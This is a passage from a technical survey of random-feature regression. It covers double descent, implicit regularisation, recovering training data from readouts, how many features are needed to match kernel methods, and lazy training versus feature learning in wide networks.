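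The noise-free divergence comes from an interaction between the training data and the random weights, so averaging over either one removes it. We can average the predictions of many models trained on the same data with different random weights, or average over many training sets. This is consistent with the singular-value explanation, because Φ depends on both the inputs and the weights, and changing either changes which directions have tiny singular values.

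### The penalty built into the kernel

In the table, when N is very large and the noise variance is 0.5, the best penalty reduces the error only from 0.189 to 0.186. At lower noise levels it doesn't help. Mei and Montanari attribute this to what they call self-induced regularisation.

When N is much larger than n and d, the kernel matrix of the training inputs is close to

μ0² + μ1²⟨x_j, x_k⟩/d, plus μ*² on the diagonal.

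The diagonal term is the implicit penalty c from the polynomial steps, but here it includes every degree above 1. Apart from the constant, the model is therefore ridge regression with a total penalty of μ*² + λ/N on a linear kernel with weight μ1².

For linear ridge regression on the kernel ⟨x, x′⟩/d, the best penalty is 1/ρ, where ρ = F_1²/(F_*² + τ²) is the signal-to-noise ratio. The best λ therefore satisfies

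(μ*² + λ/N)/μ1² = 1/ρ, which gives λ/N = μ1²/ρ − μ*².

If ρ is greater than ζ², this value is negative, so the best allowed penalty is zero. Mei and Montanari state the critical ratio as a function of ζ and n/d, but their expression simplifies to ζ² for every n. For ReLU, a vanishing penalty is best if the combined variance of the noise and the nonlinear part is less than about 36% of the linear part's variance. In the table's noisy case, ρ is 2 and the best λ is about 0.034N.

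In the limit of many features and at high signal-to-noise ratios, a model that fits noisy labels almost exactly can have the lowest test error in this family, because the built-in penalty already shrinks the linear part and the nonlinear parts of the features fit the noise. But near N = n, a positive penalty is essential.

### More peaks as the number of samples grows

When N is fixed and n grows, the error still peaks near n = N, but it can also peak earlier, near n = d. d'Ascoli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, attributes the peak at n = N to sensitivity to both the label noise and the random weights, and finds that it remains even without noise. The peak at n = d comes only from fitting label noise and forms earlier in training.

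The peak at n = d is a weakened form of the one in ordinary linear regression on d coordinates. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) explains that, without a penalty, the linear regression error diverges at n = d, and adding samples when n is just below d makes predictions worse. In a random-feature model with very large N, the built-in penalty limits the peak. For ReLU, the variance factor V is 0.27 at n = d/2, reaches about 0.47 near n = 1.4d and falls to 0.32 at n = 3d. An activation that is closer to linear has a larger ζ and a weaker built-in penalty, so its peak is sharper.

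The pattern repeats for higher degrees at the polynomial steps in n. To describe these steps, Aguirre-López and colleagues replace the features with a polynomial plus independent noise, which extends the Gaussian model to larger n and N. When N is much larger than n, the error falls at a step if the target has a component of that degree. If the target has only lower-degree components, the model fits a new set of coefficients to noise alone, and the error can peak instead.

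### When random features beat linear regression

In the proportional regime with evenly spread inputs, random features have no real advantage over linear prediction. When N is very large, random-feature regression is equivalent to linear ridge regression with a built-in penalty, so at best it matches a tuned linear model. It matches that model in the table's noisy case, and both beat plain least squares on the d coordinates, which has an error of 0.25. Without noise, plain least squares has zero error, while random features with λ → 0 have an error of 0.03.

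On real data, random features often do better than linear models. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition…*, explain this using Gaussian inputs that vary more along one direction. The variance is 1 + θ along a unit vector γ and 1 in every orthogonal direction. The label is a nonlinear function of ⟨v, x⟩ for a unit vector v, and α = ⟨γ, v⟩ measures how closely γ and v align.

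To see what a readout can pick up, consider the average product of one feature and the label. With η_i the correlation between ⟨w_i, x⟩ and ⟨v, x⟩, it is

Σ_j m_j·m̃_j·η_i^j / j!,

where m_j and m̃_j are the jth Hermite coefficients of the activation and of the label function. For evenly spread inputs η_i is about 1/√d. The linear term then adds up over N features to something that matters, and the quadratic and higher terms are too small to matter. A strong direction that agrees with the label makes every η_i larger, and the higher terms can survive.

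Demir and Doğan prove that the model behaves like a noisy linear one as long as the largest |η_i| stays of order 1/√d, which amounts to θα/√(1 + θα²) staying bounded as d grows. If γ and v are unrelated, α is about 1/√d and the condition holds for every θ that the theorem covers (θ must grow more slowly than √d). So even a strong direction doesn't produce nonlinear gains if it is unrelated to the label. When the condition fails, the theorem allows nonlinear gains but doesn't guarantee them, though they appeared in all of Demir and Doğan's experiments.

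With d = 400, N = 500 and θ = 20, the best cubic activation and the best linear one gave nearly the same error up to α = 0.3, and the cubic was clearly better above α = 0.6. With perfect agreement (α = 1), the cubic began to do better once θ passed about 11.

The activation also has to match the label function. With ReLU labels, ReLU features gained from their quadratic component, while tanh features gained nothing because tanh has no such component. With tanh labels, tanh features gained and ReLU features did not. Even in the favourable region, double descent raised the error of ReLU features above that of the tuned linear activation at intermediate sample sizes.

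The proof requires an odd activation, which excludes ReLU, but the experiments suggest that the result holds without this requirement. Demir and Doğan also classified CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with N = d = 3,072 and n = 4,000. They weakened the link between images and labels by mixing in random labels, and found that the gap between the random-feature model and its noisy linear equivalent was larger when the link was stronger.

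### Recovering the training data

The best test error often comes from models that fit every training label exactly. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters. With many more parameters, the training inputs may also be recoverable from the trained readout. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, find that this becomes possible at a second threshold of about dn parameters, where d is the number of coordinates in each input, because the n inputs contain dn numbers in total.

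Without a penalty, the trained readout â is a linear combination of the n training feature vectors φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n). Iurada and colleagues first assume that the span of these vectors is known. They prove that if N is well above dn and the features of n candidate inputs have the same span, then every candidate is close to a training input.

The proof uses the nonlinear parts of the feature vectors, which are almost perpendicular for different training inputs. If a candidate's feature vector is a linear combination of the training inputs' feature vectors, the coefficients are roughly the nonlinear similarities between the candidate and each training input, and their squares must add up to about 1. These similarities depend on the third and higher powers of the cosine of the angle between the inputs, so they are tiny unless the angle is small. The squares can therefore add up to about 1 only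 if the candidate nearly coincides with one training input. The argument fails for a linear activation, because the normalised sum of two training inputs is then a valid candidate.

The theorem assumes that n is at most of order d, that the inputs have length √d and no heavy tails, and that σ is smooth with suitable Hermite coefficients. The theorem doesn't rule out several candidates landing on the same training input, and Iurada and colleagues rule that out only for n = 2.

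An attacker who has the trained model knows â, the random weights and σ, but not the span of the training features. Iurada and colleagues therefore start from random candidate images and adjust them by gradient descent until â lies in the span of the candidates' features. They tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and trucks, for which dn is 307,200. The training error reached zero at N = 100, but the reconstruction error dropped only when N was of order dn. At N = 10dn, about three million features, the recovered images were visually indistinguishable from the originals. With ReLU, some images came out as negatives, because max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2 and the nonlinear part, |t|/2, is the same for x and −x. Adding a tanh to the activation fixed this.

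The method also worked on two-layer networks and deep residual networks with all layers trained, where the number of last-layer parameters takes the place of N. For these networks, the attacker also needs the last layer's initial weights. These tests used 10 to 100 images.

No one has yet proved that every set of candidates whose features span â is the training set, or that gradient descent finds such a set. Iurada and colleagues suspect that full recovery is impossible when N is well below dn, because N numbers of fixed precision can't store dn of them. Individual inputs, especially unusual ones, might still leak at smaller N.

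## How many features match the full kernel method?

With a well-chosen ridge penalty, the test error of a random-feature model falls towards that of its limiting kernel as N grows. The exact kernel method has to solve an n × n system, so random features save computation only if far fewer than n of them nearly match its error. Rahimi and Recht's analysis suggested that about n features were needed. Later work showed that √n or even fewer can be enough, depending on the kernel's eigenvalues, the target, the label noise and how the features are drawn.

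### Effective dimension

Write μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … for the eigenvalues of the limiting kernel (they have nothing to do with the activation constants μ0 and μ1 of the previous section). Let λ now stand for the earlier penalty divided by nN. Kernel ridge regression then inverts K_n + nλI, and λ is on the same scale as the eigenvalues. The effective dimension is

D(λ) = Σ_k μ_k/(μ_k + λ).

An eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, one equal to λ adds ½, and one far below λ adds almost nothing. D(λ) is therefore a soft count of the eigenfunctions that the method uses at penalty λ.

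For example, let μ_k = k^(−2) and λ = 10^(−4). Each term of D(λ) is then 1/(1 + (k/100)²), and the sum is (100π − 1)/2 ≈ 157. The 100 eigenvalues that are at least as large as λ contribute half of this total, and the smaller ones contribute the other half. Dividing λ by 100 makes D(λ) about ten times as large.

Two exponents summarise a problem. The decay exponent γ, between 0 and 1, is the power in the bound D(λ) ≤ constant · λ^(−γ). Eigenvalues that fall as k^(−1/γ) satisfy this bound, so γ = ½ in the example, and a smaller γ means faster decay. The smoothness exponent r of the target is a number for which Σ_k f_k²/μ_k^(2r) is finite, where f_k is the target's coefficient on the kth eigenfunction. A large r means the target has little weight on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. At r = ½, the sum is finite exactly when the target belongs to the kernel's function space.

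For r ≤ 1, shrinkage leaves a squared error of order λ^(2r), and label noise adds an error of order D(λ)/n, which scales as λ^(−γ)/n. The best penalty balances the two at λ = n^(−1/(2r+γ)), which gives an error of order n^(−2r/(2r+γ)). No method has a better worst-case rate over all problems with these exponents. With γ = r = ½ and a million samples, this penalty is 10^(−4), the value used above.

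### From n features to √n

The Kitchen Sinks bound from the first section is proportional to 1/√n + 1/√N. The second term dominates until N is of order n, and with that many features the method no longer saves computation over the full kernel method. Li, Ton and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Random Fourier Features* that analyses based on how accurately K_N approximates K also required at least order n features, although practitioners got good results with fewer.

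Rudi and Rosasco analysed the predictions of ridge regression directly. They assume bounded, continuous features, bounded labels, and a best predictor that lies in the kernel's function space. With n training samples and a ridge penalty of λ = 1/√n, on the order of √n·log n features give an excess error of order 1/√n, the same rate as exact kernel ridge regression. Ignoring logarithmic factors, training time falls from order n³ to order n², or from about 10¹⁸ operations to about 10¹² for a million samples.

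With 1,000 features, a single entry of K_N is still typically off by a few hundredths. This has little effect on the predictions because ridge regression uses only about D(λ) directions, and D(λ) is at most of order √n at this penalty. In the remaining directions, the penalty is larger than the eigenvalue, so an error in the eigenvalue barely changes the fit.

For ½ ≤ r ≤ 1, Rudi and Rosasco also prove that the kernel's faster rate survives with a number of features of order

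n^((1 + γ(2r − 1))/(2r + γ)) · log n.

This number lies between √n and n. When r = ½, it is 1/λ times the logarithm. Faster eigenvalue decay can therefore raise the number, because the kernel method reaches a lower error, which the random features must match. The theorem shows that this many features suffice, but Rudi and Rosasco did not prove a matching lower bound.

*Random feature approximation for general spectral methods* (2025) extends the √n·log n result from ridge regression to gradient descent and its accelerated versions, whose rates keep improving as r rises above 1. All of these rates assume a well-tuned penalty or stopping time, but r and γ are unknown in practice. *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features* (2026) proposes an early-stopping rule that adapts the regularisation to the data.

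### An error formula for general eigenvalues

*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) proves an error formula that depends only on n, N, λ, the noise variance τ², the eigenvalues μ_k and the target's coefficients f_k. The formula can be used to calculate how far the error with 1,000 features is from the kernel's error on a given problem, which bounds with unknown constants don't allow.

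The formula starts from an effective penalty λ_eff, the unique positive solution of

λ_eff = λ / [(1 − D(λ_eff)/n)(1 − D(λ_eff)/N)], with D(λ_eff) < min(n, N).

The equation is called self-consistent because λ_eff appears on both sides. Defilippis and colleagues write it with a square root, and squaring gives this form. Its solution is the penalty the model effectively applies to the kernel's eigenfunctions. This penalty is larger than λ because both the samples and the features are limited. The factor containing N disappears when the features are unlimited, as does the factor containing n when the samples are.

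As λ goes to zero, D(λ_eff) approaches min(n, N), so λ_eff stays positive and the limited number of samples or features acts as a penalty. *Ridgeless Regression with Random Features* (Li, Liu and Zhang, 2022) found this effect for least squares with N < n. Its bound requires about n^0.75 features for the 1/√n rate, or 32,000 for a million samples, so relying on the implicit penalty alone seems to take many features.

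Now let ℓ_k = μ_k/(μ_k + λ_eff). Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, call ℓ_k the learnability of the kth eigenfunction, and it is roughly the fraction of f_k that the fitted model recovers. The learnabilities sum to D(λ_eff), so the model has a budget of at most min(n, N) to spread over all the eigenfunctions, and the kernel determines how it spreads them. With

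δ = Σ_k ℓ_k(1 − ℓ_k) / (N − Σ_k ℓ_k²),

V = (1/n) Σ_k ℓ_k(ℓ_k + δ(1 − ℓ_k)),

the test error is

R ≈ [Σ_k f_k²(1 − ℓ_k)(1 − ℓ_k + δℓ_k) + τ²V] / (1 − V).

The terms f_k²(1 − ℓ_k)² are the loss from shrinkage. The terms with δ come from the randomness of the features and vanish as N grows. The term τ²V is the error from fitting noise. When N = n and λ → 0, V tends to 1 and the denominator tends to zero, which produces the peak described in the previous section.

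Defilippis and colleagues prove that the relative error of this approximation is of order 1/√n + 1/√N, up to logarithms, in typical cases. The bound doesn't involve the input dimension, and it holds for each fixed target. The main assumption is that weighted sums of squared eigenfunctions, evaluated at a random input, stay close to their averages, and that the same holds for the matching functions of a random weight vector. Independent, light-tailed coordinates satisfy this assumption, but many nonlinear feature maps don't. Defilippis and colleagues expect the result to hold for inputs on a sphere, but their proof doesn't yet cover that case. The result also requires technical conditions on the eigenvalues and a λ that isn't too small.

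Simon and colleagues earlier derived the same formula without a rigorous proof, by treating the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussians. Newer work still relies on such assumptions. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) assumes the same kind of concentration, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) derives its formulas for Gaussian features and uses them as an approximation for ReLU.

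The formula predicts errors on real data well. Defilippis and colleagues trained on 300 Fashion-MNIST images with a sigmoid-shaped activation and varied N at several penalties, and the measured errors lay close to the predicted curves. Simon and colleagues found similar agreement for ReLU features and 256 CIFAR-10 images. However, they took the eigenvalues and target coefficients from the full labeled data set, which a practitioner with 256 images doesn't have. They call the formula the omniscient risk estimate because it requires this information.

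### The sharp minimum

The formula also gives the smallest number of features that preserves the kernel's rate. If λ_eff is held at the kernel's best value, λ, then N affects the error only through δ, which is of order D(λ)/N. The extra error from finite N is mainly δ·Σ f_k²ℓ_k(1 − ℓ_k).

For r < ½, this sum is of order λ^(2r), the same as the kernel's own error. It is enough for N to be of order D(λ). For r > ½, the sum is of order λ, which is larger than the kernel's error, so δ has to shrink as λ^(2r−1) to compensate. The resulting minimum is

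- n^(γ/(2r+γ)) features for r ≤ ½,
- n^((2r+γ−1)/(2r+γ)) features for ½ ≤ r ≤ 1.

For n = 10⁶, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two results give:

| Problem | Kernel's error rate gives | Rudi and Rosasco: enough | Defilippis and colleagues: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, r = ½ (slowest decay) | 10^(−3) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| γ = ½, r = ½ | 10^(−4) | 10,000 | 100 |
| γ = ½, r = 1 (smoother target) | 1.6 × 10^(−5) | 4,000 | 4,000 |

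These numbers describe growth rates, and the constants matter in practice. Take μ_k = k^(−2), f_k² = k^(−3) and noise variance 1, for which γ = r = ½. With a million samples and the best penalty for each number of features, the error formula gives 0.00013 for the full kernel. The error is 0.00125 with 100 features, which is ten times the kernel's. It is 0.00017 with 1,000 features, within about 40% of the kernel's, and 0.00013 with 10,000, within about 3%.

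### Uneven features and importance sampling

The gap between 10,000 and 100 in the middle row is mostly a difference in assumptions. Define the leverage of a feature as

Σ_k (its coefficient on eigenfunction k)² / (μ_k + λ).

The average leverage over the random weights is exactly D(λ), but a single bounded feature can have leverage as high as order 1/λ. Rudi and Rosasco's theorem covers that case. The concentration assumption of Defilippis and colleagues excludes it by keeping the leverage of nearly every feature close to D(λ). When no feature's leverage is much above D(λ), another theorem of Rudi and Rosasco gives the same exponent as the sharp minimum.

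Matching the kernel can take more features when leverage is uneven, as an example with random waves shows. Let each feature be a multiple of cos(πkx) on [0, 1], with k drawn with probability 0.61/k², and scale the features so that μ_k = k^(−2). The hundredth wave comes up about once in 16,000 draws. Even with unlimited data, the readout cannot learn the part of the target on waves that were never drawn. For f_k² = k^(−3), the average error from this missing part is about 0.82/N with N features, which is 0.008 for 100 features and 0.00008 for 10,000. This feature map therefore needs about 10,000 features to approach the kernel's error of 0.00013.

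Randomly shifted copies of one periodic function, by contrast, all have the same leverage when the inputs are uniform. Rudi and Rosasco used such features to find the smallest N that brought the error within 5% of the kernel's, for n between 1,000 and 10,000. In their two settings, theory predicts that N grows as n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), and the measured values agreed within one standard deviation.

Importance sampling evens out the leverage. It draws each weight vector with probability proportional to its original density times its leverage, then rescales the feature to keep the limiting kernel the same. In the wave example at λ = 10^(−4), the hundredth wave comes up about once in 313 draws. Importance sampling reduces the number of features most when the eigenvalues fall very fast. For γ = 0 and r = ½, the number Rudi and Rosasco require drops from order n to a constant, apart from the logarithm.

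The leverage depends on λ and on the kernel's eigenfunctions, and therefore on the distribution of the inputs. It doesn't depend on the labels, so these are still fixed features. Rudi and Rosasco call their version theoretical, since nobody knows the input distribution exactly. Li and colleagues study an empirical version that replaces the leverage of w with

z_wᵀ(K_n + nλI)^(−1)z_w,

where z_w lists the feature's values on the n training inputs. Sampling this way reduces the sufficient number of features from about √n to about the effective dimension. For μ_k = k^(−2), n = 10⁶ and λ = 10^(−3), that is a drop from about 1,000 to about 50, again without constants and logarithms. But computing the leverage exactly requires the inverse of an n × n matrix, the very step that random features were meant to avoid. Li and colleagues therefore give a faster approximate scheme and prove how much accuracy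 it trades for speed. *On the Generalization Properties of Learning the Random Feature Models* (2025) uses leverage sampling in a model that also learns its activation function, and reports better results with substantially fewer features.

The Nyström method is a simpler way to adapt to the inputs. It uses the kernel similarities to a random subset of the training inputs as features. In the bounds Rudi and Rosasco compare, Nyström needs order n^(1/(2r+γ)) points, the same as plain random features at r = ½ but fewer for smoother targets. With γ = ½, r = 1 and a million samples, that is about 250 points, compared with 4,000 random features.

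### Targets outside the kernel's function space

Rudi and Rosasco's theorems require r ≥ ½, but real targets can be much rougher relative to the kernel. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) measured the exponents of ReLU features on two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In the notation here, γ ≈ 0.75 and r ≈ 0.04 for CIFAR-10, and γ ≈ 0.68 and r ≈ 0.14 for MNIST. Earlier guarantees for r < ½ also required 2r + γ to be at least about 1, but it is 0.83 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for MNIST.

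*On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (Wang, October 2026) weakens this condition to 2r + γ > α0. The embedding index α0 lies between γ and 1 and measures how much a single unusual input can stand out. It is the smallest number such that Σ_k μ_k^α e_k(x)² is bounded over all inputs x for every α above it, where e_k is the kth eigenfunction. If the eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded, as sine waves are, α0 = γ and the theorem covers every r between 0 and 1. The proof replaces a worst-case bound of order 1/λ on the influence of an input with a bound of order λ^(−α), for any α above α0. The same rates hold for heavy-tailed label noise with a finite third moment, although n must be larger.

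For r < ½, Wang's feature count for plain sampling is n^(1/(2r+γ)), up to a logarithm. This exceeds n when 2r + γ < 1, and random features then need more computation than the exact kernel method. If the leverage is even, the count falls to n^(γ/(2r+γ)), which is always below n and matches the sharp minimum of Defilippis and colleagues. With the CIFAR-10 exponents and 50,000 samples, the two formulas give about 470,000 and 19,000 features.

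Matching the kernel doesn't ensure a low error on such a target. With these exponents, the kernel's own error falls only as n^(−0.09), so halving it takes about 1,900 times as many samples.

### More features at the best penalty

At a fixed penalty λ, adding features can increase the error, as it does near N = n. Retuning λ prevents this in the error formula. Simon and colleagues proved that the formula's lowest error over all λ ≥ 0 never rises when N or n grows, for any eigenvalues and any target.

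The formula above gives a short proof. Starting from the best λ for N features, we can add features and adjust λ to keep λ_eff fixed. This is always possible because the required λ, λ_eff(1 − D(λ_eff)/n)(1 − D(λ_eff)/N), stays non-negative as N grows. The ℓ_k don't change, but δ shrinks, which lowers R because δ only adds to the error. The best λ for the larger model does at least as well as this adjusted one. The same argument works for adding samples, because that reduces V.

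Simon and colleagues state that the improvement is strict whenever the target has a component the kernel can learn. Ruben and colleagues add the condition that infinitely many eigenvalues are nonzero. A condition like this is necessary because, in the linear example with d = 100, 100 features and 100 clean samples already give zero error.

The theorem is about the formula, so it applies to a real model only as far as the formula is accurate. It also assumes the new features come from the same distribution as the old ones. Features from a different distribution change the limiting kernel and may suit the target less well. Ruben and colleagues tested the prediction on two-class CIFAR-10 with 256 samples and a varying number N of ReLU features. The error at the best penalty fell steadily as N grew, though at some fixed penalties it rose.

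The same paper shows that when we split a fixed total number of features among K models and average their predictions, the best achievable error rises with K. The increase is small as long as each model still has many more features than samples. It follows that no average of random-feature models has lower error than the limiting kernel at its best penalty.

### When a finite set is as good

Adding features always helps, but the gain is negligible once δ is small. For r ≤ ½, a small δ requires N to be well above D(λ_eff), the number of eigenfunctions the kernel method uses at its best penalty. Smoother targets need more features.

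The number of features needed to match the full kernel method depends largely on label noise. With noisy labels, the best penalty keeps the effective dimension at about n^(γ/(2r+γ)), so far fewer than n features can match the kernel. With clean labels, the kernel method has no noise to suppress and can use on the order of n eigenfunctions. Simon and colleagues show that, for power-law problems without noise, the training error of the best kernel fit becomes a vanishing fraction of its test error exactly when 2r + γ ≥ 1. The kernel's test error then falls as n^(−2r/γ) for r ≤ ½. In the formula of Defilippis and colleagues, a random-feature model matches this rate only if its number of features, N, is at least of order n. For γ = r = ½, clean labels improve the kernel's rate from n^(−2/3) to n^(−2), but the number of features required rises from n^(1/3) to n.

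In the analysis by Mei and colleagues, a random-feature model with fewer features than samples (N < n) comes close to the full kernel method if N and n lie between the same two consecutive powers of the input dimension d. For d = 1,000, three million features and 20 million samples both lie between d² and d³. Both are enough to learn the quadratic part of a target but far too few for the cubic part, so the kernel has little advantage over the random-feature model.

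## When does a wide network act like a random-feature model?

So far the hidden weights have stayed fixed because we did not train them. In a very wide network they can stay almost fixed even when gradient descent trains every weight. The network then behaves like a random-feature model or a similar model with more features. Whether this happens depends on the size of the initial weights and the learning rate, and on how both change with the width N.

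### Expanding a network around its initial weights

Take the two-layer network f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) and train both layers. If the readout weights move by b_i and the hidden weight vectors by u_i, the output changes, to first order, by

(1/√N) Σ_i b_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) + (1/√N) Σ_i a_i ⟨u_i, x⟩ σ′(⟨w_i, x⟩),

where a_i and w_i keep their initial values. The first sum is a random-feature model. The second is a linear model on Nd tangent features, one for each hidden weight. For ReLU, the tangent feature for coordinate j of w_i equals x_j when unit i is active and 0 otherwise, up to the factor a_i/√N.

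Gradient flow on the squared error (halved) changes the prediction at x at the rate

−Σ_j Θ(x, x_j)(f(x_j) − y_j),

where Θ is the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs. For this network,

Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩)σ(⟨w_i, x′⟩) + ⟨x, x′⟩ · (1/N) Σ_i a_i² σ′(⟨w_i, x⟩)σ′(⟨w_i, x′⟩).

The first sum is K_N from the opening section. If Θ stays constant during training, training the network amounts to kernel regression with Θ and no penalty, fitted to the difference between the labels and the network's initial outputs.

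The tangent part is proportional to the average of a_i². If the readout starts at zero, this part vanishes, and a sufficiently wide network in this scaling is a random-feature model even though gradient descent trains both layers. If the a_i have variance 1 and the units are ReLUs, the tangent part on the four corners equals 1 for a corner with itself and 0 for any two different corners, because neighbouring corners are perpendicular and no unit is active on two opposite ones. It gives all four patterns the same eigenvalue, 0.25, whereas the random-feature part gives the product x1·x2 only 0.09.

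### What tangent features add

A network with N units and d-dimensional inputs has N random features but Nd tangent features. Ghorbani and colleagues show that, for inputs on a sphere and unlimited data, when N lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), random features can fit polynomials only up to degree ℓ, while tangent features can fit them up to degree ℓ + 1. Both results require a suitable activation, such as a shifted ReLU.

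A tangent model can fit more than a random-feature model with the same number of units because it has more parameters. To represent every purely quadratic function in 100 dimensions, a random-feature model needs at least 5,049 units, while the same parameter-counting argument gives a lower bound of 51 for a tangent model. With equal numbers of parameters, the two models can fit polynomials of the same degree. The tangent model still needs less computation, since a prediction with p parameters in d dimensions takes on the order of p operations, compared with pd for random features.

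Tangent features don't reduce the number of samples, because the earlier limit on samples applies to every kernel without a preferred direction.

In Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations, the tangent model learned the quadratic target that random features had failed to learn, and its error seemed to fall towards zero as n grew. On the cubic target, the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i, it never did better than a constant prediction.

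### When the weights barely move

Lazy training is training in which the first-order expansion stays accurate until the end. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a criterion for the squared loss that applies to any differentiable model. Let r be the size of the initial error, D the size of the model's first derivative in its weights and H the size of its second derivative. To remove the error, the weights have to move a distance of about r/D. Over that distance the derivative changes by about H·r/D, which is a fraction

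κ = r·H/D²

of its starting value. If κ is much smaller than 1, the features barely change.

Multiplying the model's output by a factor α multiplies both D and H by α, so κ falls as 1/α if r stays bounded. r stays bounded if the initial output is zero, for example because hidden units are paired with identical weights and opposite readouts. Chizat and colleagues prove that, for large α and a fixed training time, the weights move by order 1/α and the paths of the true and linearised models differ by order 1/α². Almost any model can therefore train lazily, whatever its width. Large initial weights have the same effect, since multiplying all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network by t multiplies its output by t².

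The effect of width depends on the factor α in front of the sum. Suppose f = α Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩), all initial weights are of order 1, and the output has to change by order 1. If that change is spread across all N units, each unit's weights move by about 1/(αN).

- With α = 1/√N, each unit moves by about 1/√N, or 1% for 10,000 units. The second-order terms add up to α·N·(1/√N)² = 1/√N, so the linear approximation improves with width. The learning rate that produces these moves in a fixed number of steps is of order 1.
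- With α = 1/N, each unit moves by order 1, however wide the network is, and the second-order terms are as large as the first-order ones. The learning rate has to grow in proportion to N. Theorists call the limit the mean-field limit.

Infinite width alone therefore doesn't make training lazy. Chizat and colleagues compared the scalings α = 1/N and α = 1/√N by training student networks on labels from a network with three ReLU units in 100 dimensions. As the student grew wider, its test error stayed close to zero with 1/N, but it generalised poorly with 1/√N. In another test, with 1,000 samples and 50 student units, larger initial weights raised the test error until it levelled off at the linearised model's error.

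### Scalings for deeper networks

Yang and Hu (2020) extended this comparison to networks with many layers in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They define a scaling as a rule for how the initial weights, their multipliers and the learning rate depend on N. They prove that if training under a scaling neither blows up nor leaves the function unchanged, then in the limit of large N either the last hidden layer's activations change during training or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as N grows.

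The table gives the sizes for stochastic gradient descent. The middle columns concern a single weight between two hidden layers, including its multiplier.

| Scaling | Learning rate | Initial weight | Change in the weight | Change in an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent-kernel scaling | order 1 | N^(−1/2) | N^(−3/2) | N^(−1/2) |
| Standard initialisation, squared loss | 1/N | N^(−1/2) | N^(−3/2) | N^(−1/2) |
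| Maximal update (μP) | order 1 | N^(−1/2) | 1/N | order 1 |
| Standard initialisation, cross-entropy loss | N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) | 1/N | order 1 |

At N = 10,000 a typical hidden weight starts at 0.01. It moves by 0.000001 in the first two rows and by 0.0001 in the last two. The larger move is only 1% of the initial weight, but it can change the activations completely, because the weight changes line up with the incoming activations and their contributions add up, while the contributions of the random initial weights mostly cancel.

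Yang and Hu's maximal update scaling (μP) shrinks the initial readout so that the largest stable learning rate no longer falls with width. On Word2Vec, which learns vectors for words from text, the word vectors stayed essentially random in the tangent-kernel limit but separated US cities from states in the μP limit. The μP limit also beat both the kernel and finite-width networks on word analogies, and the finite networks approached it as they grew wider. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* proves that, under μP, a very wide network can learn features and still reach a global minimum of the loss.

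The last row of the table explains why large models can learn features with the standard initialisation and one learning rate for all layers, the setup most practitioners use. In theory, this rate must fall as 1/N, which would freeze the features. But *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) found that the best rates for image classifiers and GPT-style language models fall more slowly, often as about 1/√N. The paper rules out two explanations based on finite width and traces the effect to the loss function. With squared error, too large a step makes the outputs too large, which makes the next gradient larger still, and training diverges. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each output is the predicted probability minus the label, which never exceeds 1 in size. The outputs can then grow like √N while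 the loss, gradients and activations stay bounded, and the hidden layers keep learning.

The kernel description also fails when a network is trained with cross-entropy for a long time. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its outputs larger, without limit. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows this in a network of width 2,000 trained on six points on a circle. The kernel at initialisation was stable across widths, but both the outputs and the kernel diverged during training.

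### Frozen kernels and trained networks on images

The test on real data is whether networks perform as well when forced to train lazily. Chizat and colleagues forced lazy training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by multiplying the output of standard convolutional networks by 10⁷. They widened the networks seven- or eightfold so that the linear regime would perform as well as possible.

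| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, trained normally | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, trained normally | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The lazy networks could barely fit the training images, so part of the gap comes from slow optimisation. Their tangent kernels were badly conditioned, with some eigenvalues so small that gradient descent hardly moved along the corresponding directions. Chizat and colleagues quote 77.4% accuracy for a linearised network that other researchers designed to avoid this problem, and 84.2% for an earlier method based on random features. A well-designed random feature map thus beat the linearised versions of two standard networks by more than 20 points, but did worse than the same networks trained normally.

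*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested how close practical networks come to the kernel regime by checking a condition that limits how much a network's gradients may change near its starting point. A two-layer ReLU network with 16 training points violated the condition even at a width of 10 million. Theory predicts that the change shrinks with width N as N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the width. For a wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measured quantity was many orders of magnitude too large, and more data made it worse. The condition is sufficient, but not necessary, for one particular algorithm to converge quickly, and the test used random points around the start instead of the path that training takes. Violating the condition removes the theoretical guarantee but doesn't prove that the network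 leaves the kernel regime.

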